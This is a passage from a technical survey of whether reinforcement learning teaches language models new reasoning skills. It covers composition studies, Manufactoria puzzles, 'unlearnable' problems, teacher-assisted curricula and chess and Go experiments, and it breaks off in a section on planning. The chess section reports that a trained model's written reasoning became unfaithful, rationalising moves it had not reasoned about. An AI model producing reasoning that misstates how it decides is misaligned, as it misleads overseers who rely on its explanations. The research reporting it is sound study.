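Zhang and colleagues' mixed decoder had a similar effect on AIME. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the reinforced model 3.2, and the mixture, in which the base model borrows tokens from the reinforced model, 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the base and reinforced models each solved about 61% of the problems, and the mixture solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the reinforced model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly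 misses significance. The mixture also requires running both models for every token. So the choices taught by reinforcement helped on problems that the reinforced model itself failed to solve in 256 attempts.

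## When does reinforcement learning add a skill the starting model lacked?

GRPO gets no signal from a problem the model never solves, so the model can learn to solve it only indirectly. Practice on other problems may carry over, or the verifier may reward partial progress. The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill comes from experiments that used one of these two methods. Most of them use artificial tasks, which let researchers control what the model already knows and generate as many new problems as they need.

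In May 2025, Liu and colleagues made one of the earliest claims of discovery in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), arguing that continuing ordinary training for much longer expands what a model can solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, locate that expansion in tasks where the base model did poorly, namely two-dimensional letter puzzles. This may explain why Yang later found no such expansion in ProRL v2 on physics. Physics problems are common in pretraining text and letter puzzles are rare, so a starting model probably has more left to discover in the puzzles. Sun and colleagues caution that the training data in this kind of study mix many subjects and difficulties, so when a model improves, it is hard to tell what it learned or from which problems.

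### More reliable steps and longer chains

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, every step has to be right, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole chain in $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the chain 90% of the time. The effect on a chain of 100 steps is much larger:

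$$0.9^{100}\approx 0.000027,\qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

The starting model completes the long chain about once in 38,000 attempts, so it has less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 1,000 attempts. After training, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The long solution counts as a discovery, although training only improved the reliability of steps that the model already got right nine times in ten. With 90% reliability per step, a model has about an even chance of completing a chain of six or seven steps. With 99% reliability, it has about the same chance of completing a chain of 69.

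In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four artificial systems of calculation. In one, ordinary arithmetic is written as navigation, with distances in base 7 and the letters a to g for the digits 0 to 6. For example, FWD(ad) plus BACK(ef) means 3 minus 33, and the answer is BACK(ec), or −30. The others use the rotors of a simplified Enigma machine, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's Cube. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 100 steps of GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on 800 expressions with two to five operations.

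Before training, the researchers made 128 attempts at each test expression and set aside the expressions that a model never solved. After training, the success rate was at least one in eight on 22.6% of these expressions, and it averaged about 60% across that 22.6%. The success rate on a whole expression also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

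The limit of 128 attempts weakens the claim that these skills were new. Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a chain of five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, so the whole chain succeeds 0.24% of the time. Training that raises each step to 70% raises the chain's success rate to 17%. Before training, the model would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but it would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Yue and colleagues made 1,024 attempts on two of their benchmarks, and by that standard the example would count as sharpening an existing skill.

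Part of the later gain may also have come from learning how to format an answer, as in the short run by Du and colleagues. Wang and colleagues counted only exact answers in a box, and the average reward started near zero even on the single operations used for training.

The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an objective that maximises average reward without protecting any particular skill. The Qwen models declined much less.

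### Does combining skills need its own practice?

An expression with five operations specifies which operations to perform, but in most mathematics and programming, a solver also has to work out which skills to combine. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. In their experiment, the model predicts what a function does to a string of characters. A model that knows $f$ and $g$ separately then has to work out $f(g(x))$.

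The released training data contain 118,000 examples for an initial round of imitation and, for reinforcement learning, 500,000 problems at each of two levels of composition. The test problems go up to level 8. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models acquired new skills by composing old ones. Their result is strongest as evidence about composition, since the models had already learned the individual functions. The task was also deliberately simple, with a fixed rule determining every answer.

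In December 2025, Park, Kaur and Arora studied skill composition using the number puzzle Countdown. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) cites their study and one by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that models learn individual skills through imitation and learn to compose them through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues add that such studies found substantial gains in pass@k. On Countdown, pass@k can rise despite the loss of variety that Zhou and Li measured, because a puzzle needs only one valid solution.

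In other experiments, models learned individual skills but usually could not combine them. On *OMEGA* (2025), a set of controlled mathematics problems, models that practised two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. Gains carried over only when the skills were conceptually close and training had reinforced them enough. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

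*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more direct test. Each problem chains several calculations, and the model has to pass each result to the next part. The experimenters ran reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Models improved substantially if their earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples they did not improve at all, even though they could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

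The length of the training problems might explain the conflict. A model that knows two functions could occasionally get a short composition right without practice, and GRPO can build on those successes. A model that has never seen a chain may fail every problem with three to five parts and so earn no reward. If so, both experiments show reinforcement learning extending an ability to compose once the model has a little of it, and they differ in where the first successes come from. Running both tasks with chains of gradually increasing length would test this.

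*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, whereas training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. It therefore recommends checkable multi-step problems over exercises in single skills. For example, an agent that can search a database and update a calendar still has to learn how the search result should determine the update. Wang and colleagues' success with single-step training fits this pattern, since their expressions left the model little to decide about the order of operations.

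### From no successes to every problem

The experiment by Sun and colleagues is probably the clearest case of discovery. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. In their version, the model writes a program in a new language with two special components, a puller and a painter. No model could have seen this language in pretraining, and the puzzles are also new. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

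Their starting model was an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. With no success in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Sun and colleagues then compared three ways of training on 742 other puzzles from the same family:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 only if the program passes every test case | No progress |
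| The share of test cases passed | Early progress, but it levelled off after about 100 steps with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| The share of test cases first, then only full passes | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit alone probably fails because a wrong program can pass many tests. For instance, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejecting is correct. But training with partial credit got the model to the point where it occasionally wrote a complete solution, which the stricter reward could then reinforce. A Go program can become able to find the ten improbable moves in the same way.

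Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", meaning abrupt learning after a long period without visible progress. Ordinary sampling can explain much of the delay. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. If one program in 10,000 was fully correct when the reward changed, the model produced a success about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. Each success made the next one slightly more likely, so progress accelerated. The curve would look flat for most of that time even if the model was improving continuously.

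The final model solved every test puzzle, none of which it had trained on, so it had not merely memorised solutions. But the experiment was narrow. All 842 puzzles belong to one family, and a strategy that solves one is likely to solve the rest. The method also depends on a source of partial credit. In programming, test cases provide it with little effort, but grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution takes a lot of work.

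Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills transfer, using programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems. They also combined skills they had practised separately, such as simulating a rotating container and a rotating object, although accuracy fell as the problems became more complex. Combining skills worked better here than *OMEGA* found in mathematics, perhaps because a programmer can often write two features as separate pieces of code. The models mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly. The second prediction from AlphaGo is about new strategies of that kind, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for combining known skills.

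### Problems at the edge of competence

Partial credit and easier practice problems both work by letting the model succeed often enough to learn. In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue published a controlled study of pretraining, mid-training (further training on selected text after the main pretraining run) and reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for the condition that training problems should be at the edge of the model's competence, meaning hard but sometimes solvable.

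The edge has a simple mathematical description. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ independent attempts contains both a success and a failure is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

The chance that a group of attempts at a problem includes both successes and failures is highest when the model's success rate is $p = 0.5$. For groups of 16, this chance exceeds 90% when the success rate is between about 13% and 87%, and falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%. The common practice of keeping problems that a model solves 20% to 80% of the time therefore keeps the chance above 90% for groups of this size.

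A fixed set of problems that the model sometimes solves soon becomes too easy, and the problems on which it could discover something new are harder ones that it rarely solves. A curriculum can reach those problems in stages by measuring difficulty again as the model improves. If practice on problems the model solves 30% of the time raises its success rate on harder problems from 0.1% to 10%, those harder problems can form the next stage. AlphaGo didn't need this measurement because self-play gave it stronger opponents as it improved.

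### When a teacher supplies the missing solutions

Cai and colleagues built a curriculum of this kind in June 2026, with help from a teacher model. Before each round, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find problems at or just beyond its limit. The teacher then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. They fine-tuned the model on the solutions, then trained it with GRPO on problems in a selected range of difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times for each of five models and compared the results with ordinary RLVR.

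The scores below are pass@256 in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Starting model | Teacher solutions, three rounds | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 103 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
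| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 70 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also count 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 others that the starting models had solved.

This does not establish that reinforcement learning produced the gain. The curriculum differs from ordinary RLVR in its choice of problems and its use of a teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues report no run that used the solutions without reinforcement learning afterwards, and none that used the curriculum without a teacher. Yue and colleagues found that distillation widens coverage by itself, so imitation could account for part of the improvement.

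A hundred solutions can't contain the methods for hundreds of unrelated problems, so the teacher probably did not supply each missing answer. But the teacher's instructions included a check halfway through each solution and a brief look at an alternative approach. In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, such habits were enough to prepare a Llama model for reinforcement learning. The teacher may have supplied habits that reinforcement learning then used, in which case the gain came from both together.

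The results for Qwen3-8B weaken the case that a teacher is necessary. Ordinary RLVR raised the model's average pass@256 by 14.2 points and did better than the curriculum on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. It seems to have widened coverage, although the starting scores raise doubts about how much.

Those scores are surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8% on MATH-500 with a single attempt. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.8% for the same model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two figures are 9.2% and 33.3%. A tight token limit or a strict answer checker could produce such low scores. If so, some problems would look unsolved only because the model's answers were unfinished or badly formatted. The counts of unsolved problems also need caution, because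 the pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that it failed 53 test problems before training, but Cai and colleagues count 86.

Chen, Qin and colleagues tried to provide similar help without a stronger teacher. They used RLVR to train a copy of the model as a "decomposer", which splits a problem into simpler questions. They rewarded the decomposer when a solver given its questions solved the original problem at least once. The questions were short and vague, usually two with about 60 tokens in total, and did not reveal answers.

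A second copy then trained on the original problems with GRPO. When it did poorly on a problem, it tried again with the hints, and training then taught it to produce its successful solutions without them. The hints play a role similar to search in AlphaGo Zero because they give the model better solutions to imitate than it produces unaided.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average single-attempt accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.9% to 23.4% with GRPO and to 26.5% with the hints. Doubling the number of GRPO attempts per problem from 32 to 64 gave no improvement. Fine-tuning on a teacher's worked solutions lowered the average to 18.3%, so imitating a stronger model doesn't always help. For the other three models, the hints added only 0.7 to 1.2 points over GRPO. These results show that a model can improve its own training without a stronger teacher. They don't show that its coverage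 grew, because they measure only single-attempt accuracy.

### Problems that stay unlearnable

Chen, He and Zhao found many problems that models sometimes solved during training but still failed to learn, which suggests that a lack of successes is not the only obstacle. They trained three small models on mathematics and looked at the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they ran each experiment three times and counted only problems that were unlearnable in every run.

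| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct answer during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. They do not add up to 100 because some problems changed category between runs.

Chen, He and Zhao tested several explanations on the two smaller setups, mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave every problem the same ratio of correct to incorrect attempts by replaying earlier successes. They loosened the limits that GRPO places on each update. They also trained on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 attempts at each. None of these changes closed the gap. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model did not help with the unlearnable problems either, although it improved performance on the others.

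Curricula also failed. Training on the learnable problems first did not help the model learn the unlearnable ones later. In another test, GPT-5 split the unlearnable problems into subproblems whose answers led directly to the solution. The small model learned the subproblems easily but still made little progress on the original problems. This agrees with *OMEGA*'s conclusion that mastering the parts of a problem does not guarantee being able to solve all of it.

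Chen, He and Zhao looked for the cause in the gradients, the directions in which each problem's correct solutions would push the model's weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for problem $i$, which points towards making its correct solutions more probable. A small training step of size $\eta$ on problem $j$ changes the log-probability of the solutions to problem $i$ by approximately

$$\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

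Practice on one problem helps with another if their gradients point in similar directions, but has almost no effect if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. The easy problems had very similar gradients, while the gradients of the unlearnable problems resembled neither each other nor those of the rest of the training set. Even new problems that GPT-5 wrote to require the same strategy often had quite different gradients.

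This suggests that the success of Sun and colleagues also depended on how similar their puzzles were. All of them required variations on one strategy, so a rare success on any puzzle probably helped with the rest. In a collection of competition problems, solving one helps much less with the others.

Another explanation is that the model never truly solved the unlearnable problems. GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers to these problems much lower than the reasoning on learnable problems, and the gap widened during training. In one example, the model confuses a three-dimensional region with a square, multiplies the square's area by an irrelevant fraction and happens to get the right volume, 32. Rewarding such an attempt reinforces mistakes that won't help on other problems. A stricter verifier might therefore move many of these problems into the group with no correct solutions.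 Flawed reasoning would not explain why fine-tuning on the larger model's solutions failed, but a model with half a billion parameters may be too small to learn some of them.

Longer training sharply raised the reward on some unlearnable problems while accuracy on separate validation problems fell, so the model was probably memorising. A sudden jump in training reward is therefore weak evidence of a new skill unless performance also rises on new problems, as it did in the Manufactoria experiment.

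Mid-training may help more than changes to reinforcement learning. Chen, He and Zhao compared a Llama base model with two versions that had received 20 billion tokens of mid-training. In both versions, the gradients of hard problems were more similar to those of the other problems than in the base model, so practice should transfer better. They did not test whether reinforcement learning could then teach these models to solve the problems that had been unlearnable.

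## What happens when the language-model pipeline is run on chess?

Outsiders rarely know what data a large language model was pretrained on, so when a skill appears after reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell whether the skill is new. Chess largely avoids this problem because researchers can train a small model only on recorded games and use a chess program to grade every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026, revised that November), Shen, Li and colleagues trained language models this way through the whole sequence, from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their study is probably the most direct test so far of the comparison with AlphaGo.

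### From human games to puzzles

The models have between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. They work like ordinary language models, except that their vocabulary has only 81 tokens, which spell out chess moves. The games and puzzles come from Lichess, an online chess server.

| Stage | Material |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to about 52 billion tokens of fast games by players rated 800 to 3,000 |
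| SFT | 33,000 puzzles, each with a synthetic chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | 62,300 puzzles, 70% of them from the two easiest of five difficulty bands |
| Testing | 1,480 other puzzles, spread over the five bands |

Shen and colleagues removed every game that passed through a position from the puzzles, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

Game records contain moves but no reasoning, so the researchers had to manufacture the chains of thought:

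1. A pretrained model with 200 million parameters samples eight candidate first moves for a puzzle.
2. It plays about eight continuations from each candidate, choosing the moves for both sides. A continuation is typically about five moves long.
3. A program discards illegal moves and merges continuations that start the same way into a tree.
4. The program writes the tree out as text, one line of play after another, and finishes each branch before it starts the next.
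5. A chess engine such as Stockfish picks the best continuation, which follows the trace as the answer.

Each resulting trace is a look-ahead search written without words. An engine far stronger than any human chose the answers, so SFT on these traces is not purely imitation of humans. AlphaGo's imitation stage had no such engine to learn from.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own trace and then plays its solution against the puzzle's prescribed replies. It receives a reward of 1 if it finds every move and 0 otherwise. One puzzle requires four correct moves in a row, so a model that found each move 70% of the time would solve it in 24% of its attempts. GRPO compares eight attempts at each puzzle.

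This setup has no self-play, no value network and no search outside the model's own text, so it tests something close to AlphaGo's 2016 policy-gradient stage with a chain of thought added.

### Imitation affects how much reinforcement adds

Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to 36 reinforcement runs on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

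$R$ is pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and $L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves in games outside its training data. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning. The first term gives the model's performance at a reference amount of computation, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The second gives the gain from each tenfold increase in $C$.

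Models that predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and performance had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest reinforcement learning budget considered and 0.99 at the largest. The correlation should have weakened as the budget grew if reinforcement learning gradually made the imitation stage irrelevant. Its increase is therefore evidence against the fourth prediction from AlphaGo, at least within this range of budgets.

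Models with more pretraining data also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement compute. Making the model larger had a weaker effect. Reinforcement learning achieved little when it started from a weakly pretrained model, probably in part because successes were too rare for GRPO.

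The formula predicts new runs fairly well within the range of the data. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 points. When they left out all the runs with 680 million parameters, the error rose to about 5 points, so predictions for much larger models would be shaky.

The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, since it adds a fixed amount to pass@1 with every tenfold increase in compute, and pass@1 cannot exceed 100%. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to begin levelling off. On the four easier bands, their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. This counts somewhat against the third prediction, that gains continue with more reinforcement compute. But the models were tiny and trained on a fixed set of puzzles, without self-play to supply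 new ones.

For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues used the formula to extrapolate to larger models. They estimate that the best share rises from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is the best choice. Performance changes little near the optimum, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

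These results are all for a single attempt. In the larger models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16, whereas more pretraining improved both. Yue and colleagues found a similar split in mathematics, but the chess result is cleaner because the pretraining data could not have contained the test positions. However, 16 attempts are too few to measure coverage.

To check whether the formula applies beyond chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and trained each with SFT and reinforcement learning on math problems. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining led to faster gains. The numbers from chess should not carry over, however. For instance, pretraining loss falls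 much faster with additional data in chess than in language.

### Three ways the choice of moves changes

Because every chess position has a short list of legal moves, researchers can measure how reinforcement learning changes the probability of each one. Shen and colleagues did this for a model with 50 million parameters. For each puzzle, they sampled 128 traces and averaged the move probabilities that followed them.

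They first tested whether reinforcement had simply sharpened the SFT model, as Karan and Du's power sampling sharpens a base model. If so, raising all the SFT model's move probabilities to the same power and rescaling them should reproduce the reinforced model's. After 750 steps, the best single exponent was 1.35, which means some sharpening, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models. Even fitting a separate exponent to each puzzle accounted for a median of only 49%.

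The researchers then looked at whether the correct move was among the model's three most probable moves before and after training. They highlight three kinds of change:

| Change | Definition | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a correct move | The correct move was already in the top three and becomes more probable | Dominates on easy puzzles |
| "Tail discovery" | The correct move had a probability below 5% and was outside the top three, then enters it | More common on harder puzzles |
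| Amplifying a wrong move | The correct move stays outside the top three, and the model's favourite wrong move becomes more probable | More common on harder puzzles |

Training makes wrong moves more likely on these test puzzles even though they never earn a reward. The model didn't train on these puzzles, so the change must come from habits it learned on others. A preference for checks and captures, for example, would help on many easy puzzles and mislead the model on some hard ones. Such habits may also explain the flat pass@16, since mistakes that become more likely on some puzzles can offset correct moves newly found on others.

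One puzzle from the hardest band shows two of these changes together. After pretraining, the model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the right one remained unlikely. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move became the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a considerable share of the probability.

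### Were the raised moves out of reach?

Shen and colleagues describe the moves in the second category as nearly absent before reinforcement. Whether raising them counts as discovery depends on how far below 5% they started. The formula used earlier for move 37 gives the chance that the SFT model would play such a move at least once:

| Probability before reinforcement | Within 64 samples | Within 1,024 samples |
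|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 47% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% |

The model could easily have sampled a move that started just below 5%. That is a high threshold for chess, because a typical position has about 35 legal moves and a player choosing at random would pick each with a probability of about 3%. Shen and colleagues do not report how the starting probabilities were distributed, and they put a move at 4% in the same category as a move at one in a million.

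The definition is also loose because a move only has to enter the top three after training, however small its probability. Reinforcement learning made the model's probabilities much more concentrated on its top choices. If the first choice has 95% and the second has 4%, a move can rank third with less than 1%. Some of the discoveries may therefore hardly affect how the model plays.

Counting single moves can understate what the model learned, because a puzzle usually requires several. If the SFT model plays each move of a three-move solution 5% of the time, it plays all three about once in 8,000 attempts and has only a 12% chance of solving the puzzle within 1,024 attempts. Solving it reliably after reinforcement learning would count as a discovery. Such cases may be uncommon, since later moves are often easy to find once a player has seen the first.

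The flat pass@16 suggests that discoveries of this kind were few, or that losses on other puzzles cancelled them out. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement does more than sharpen every choice equally, but weak evidence that it finds moves the SFT model could not. Sampling the SFT model several thousand times on the puzzles with raised moves would help to settle the second point, and would take little compute for a model this small.

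### Broader search, but hardly deeper

The traces are lists of moves, so a program can turn them back into trees and measure how the model searches. In the models with 20 and 50 million parameters, reinforcement learning made the trees broader. The models considered more alternatives at each point, but their longest lines stayed about the same length or became slightly shorter.

The quality of the search also improved. By Stockfish's ranking, the models proposed better moves for themselves and, to a lesser extent, better replies for the opponent. They mentioned the correct first move more often and were more likely to play the best move they considered. But the gains shrank quickly with depth. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces contained the first four moves of the correct line, counting both sides, even though any legal reply by the opponent counted as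 correct. The models performed worst on continuations of more than five moves.

Predicting the opponent seems to be part of the difficulty. In one test on models after SFT, Shen and colleagues replaced the opponent's moves in a trace with the correct ones and let the model continue, which improved its pass@1. A model that predicts the wrong reply spends the rest of the line on a position that will never arise. The training material may also have limited search depth, since the SFT traces averaged only about five moves and most of the reinforcement puzzles were easy. The researchers suggest that SFT examples with deeper, more systematic search might help.

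### General language models reach a plateau

Most developers want to know whether reinforcement learning can teach an existing model a new subject. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chess a year before the study by Shen and colleagues. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on 19,200 puzzle positions, without first teaching them the game.

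They compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was a win probability estimated by a separate chess network, which can solve 95.4% of puzzles. With the dense reward, a model can learn from a decent move even when it never finds the best one. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama learned nothing useful from the sparse reward. The dense reward generally did better, but every model levelled off at or below 25% to 30% of puzzles solved. A chess program rated 1,800, the level of a good club player, solves 66.5%.

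Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on about 1,000 chess explanations from o3, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but after further reinforcement learning neither performed better than before, and Llama performed worse. A lack of reasoning habits was apparently not the problem.

Further tests point to a lack of chess knowledge. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the models ever wrote down the resulting position correctly, though a single wrong character counted as failure. When choosing the better of two moves, the best model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. During reinforcement learning, the models made no real progress unless the prompt listed every legal move. They also learned much better with standard chess notation than with a computer notation that Hwang and colleagues suspect is rarer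 in pretraining text.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning cannot supply knowledge missing from pretraining. Their evidence is suggestive, but the runs lasted only 150 steps, or about 154,000 attempts. In the Manufactoria experiment by Sun and colleagues, success came only after several hundred steps, so a longer run might have moved past the plateau.

The comparison with the small chess models makes the explanation more convincing. Llama-3.1-8B has 400 times as many parameters as those 20-million-parameter models, yet the best of them had an estimated ceiling of 47%. The two studies used different test puzzles, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Llama's size evidently didn't make up for having seen too little chess.

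### Better moves with worse explanations

If missing knowledge causes the plateau, teaching a general model chess before reinforcement learning should help. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 60 million tokens and then applied a variant of GRPO. They reported in April 2026 that the resulting models beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several of their chess tests.

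The study compared two kinds of SFT data, each mixed with smaller amounts of other chess text. "Best Move" examples give a position and immediately answer with one move. "Best Line" examples give a position, continue with four to six moves of best play by both sides, and end with how much the position has improved or worsened.

| Measure | Best Move: after SFT | Best Move: after reinforcement | Best Line: after SFT | Best Line: after reinforcement |
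|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, when asked for a move without a list | 55% | 98% | 52% | 93% |
| Picks the best of five moves | 29% | 60% | 28% | 57% |
| Quality of reasoning, out of 10 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The two models ended up playing about equally well, but the Best Move model's reasoning became unfaithful, meaning that it did not match the move the model then played. In one example, the reasoning covers moving the king to f2 and making the rooks more active, but the model then moves a piece from b2 to b3, which does not appear in the reasoning.

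This can happen because the reward depends only on the move. The Best Move examples trained the model to choose a move immediately. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it may still select the move first, and that the reasoning only rationalises it. Best Line training teaches a model to follow a move to its consequences, so its reasoning is more likely to contribute to the choice.

Another language model assigned the quality scores, which combine faithfulness with how effective and efficient the reasoning is. On faithfulness alone, its scores agreed only moderately with those of two of the researchers (correlations of 0.68 and 0.43), but a fall from 5.0 to 2.2 is too large to dismiss as noise. The fall shows that a model can score higher at chess after reinforcement learning without its written reasoning getting better. The Best Move model had probably become better at recognizing good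 moves immediately, much as AlphaGo's policy network improved without looking ahead.

A model trained to imitate a search procedure does not necessarily learn to search, either. One of the other datasets described tree search in English, including the evaluation of each branch, and was among the less effective. A small model trained on it soon predicted 71% of the tokens with near certainty because it had learned the stock phrases, but the moves and evaluations remained hard to predict. The traces used by Shen and colleagues avoid this problem because they contain almost nothing but moves.

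Several measurements taken after SFT predicted how good a model would be after reinforcement learning. They included its test scores, the quality of its reasoning and the share of legal moves among those it mentioned. As in the chess scaling formula, the earlier stage largely determined how far reinforcement learning could go. However, all the experiments used one base model, and the best final model still played full games poorly against o3.

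### A language model that plays Go

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to Go. They trained their model, LoGos, from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For SFT, they had KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses MCTS, analyse 10 million positions from human games. A template turned each analysis into text that compares several moves and chooses one. They mixed this text with long worked solutions in mathematics and programming, then trained the models with GRPO, using KataGo's ranking of the moves to set the reward.

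The test has 1,000 positions, and a move counts as correct if it is among KataGo's candidates. After SFT, the models scored between 60% and 70%. Reinforcement learning raised their scores to about 88%, level with a network trained to imitate top amateurs and professionals. Ma and colleagues therefore describe LoGos as playing at a professional level. The test is weak evidence for that claim because it is lenient enough that a network that imitates beginners scores 67.4%.

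Without the Go examples, models trained with reinforcement learning never reached even the beginners' score. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which already wrote long chains of thought, did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models. As in chess, general reasoning habits did not make up for missing knowledge of the game.

The form of the examples mattered too. A 7-billion-parameter model trained through SFT to answer with a move and no analysis scored below 50% even after reinforcement learning. In chess, Dionisopoulos and colleagues had found this kind of training highly effective. The input may explain the difference, since their chess model received a diagram of the board, whereas LoGos received only the list of moves so far and had to work out the position. LoGos's accuracy fell as games grew longer, and adding a diagram largely fixed that.

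LoGos's explanations were also less reliable than its moves. Strong amateur players judged 226 of its answers and rated 96.5% of the moves correct, but only about 55% of the explanations. Many of the other explanations were too vague to judge, and some misused Go's specialised terms.

KataGo does not get stronger as LoGos improves, unlike the search that trained AlphaGo Zero. Both the reward and the test depend on KataGo's evaluations, so if LoGos found a good move that KataGo had overlooked, it would count as a mistake in both.

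## Does the ability to plan come from imitation or from reinforcement?

After reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues' chess models wrote out broader searches but hardly deeper ones. Written search is the easiest kind of planning to observe, but a language model might also look ahead inside its network before it writes anything, or produce text that looks planned without looking ahead at all. Imitation alone can apparently produce a little internal look-ahead. Reinforcement makes language models' planned behaviour more reliable, but the idea that it also deepens their internal look-ahead is still mostly conjecture.

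### Three things people call planning

Planning here means choosing a step because of a computed consequence several steps later. Good results alone don't show that a model has planned.

| What people call planning | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written search | A chain of thought tries a chess move, rejects it and tries another | Changing the written search changes the answer |
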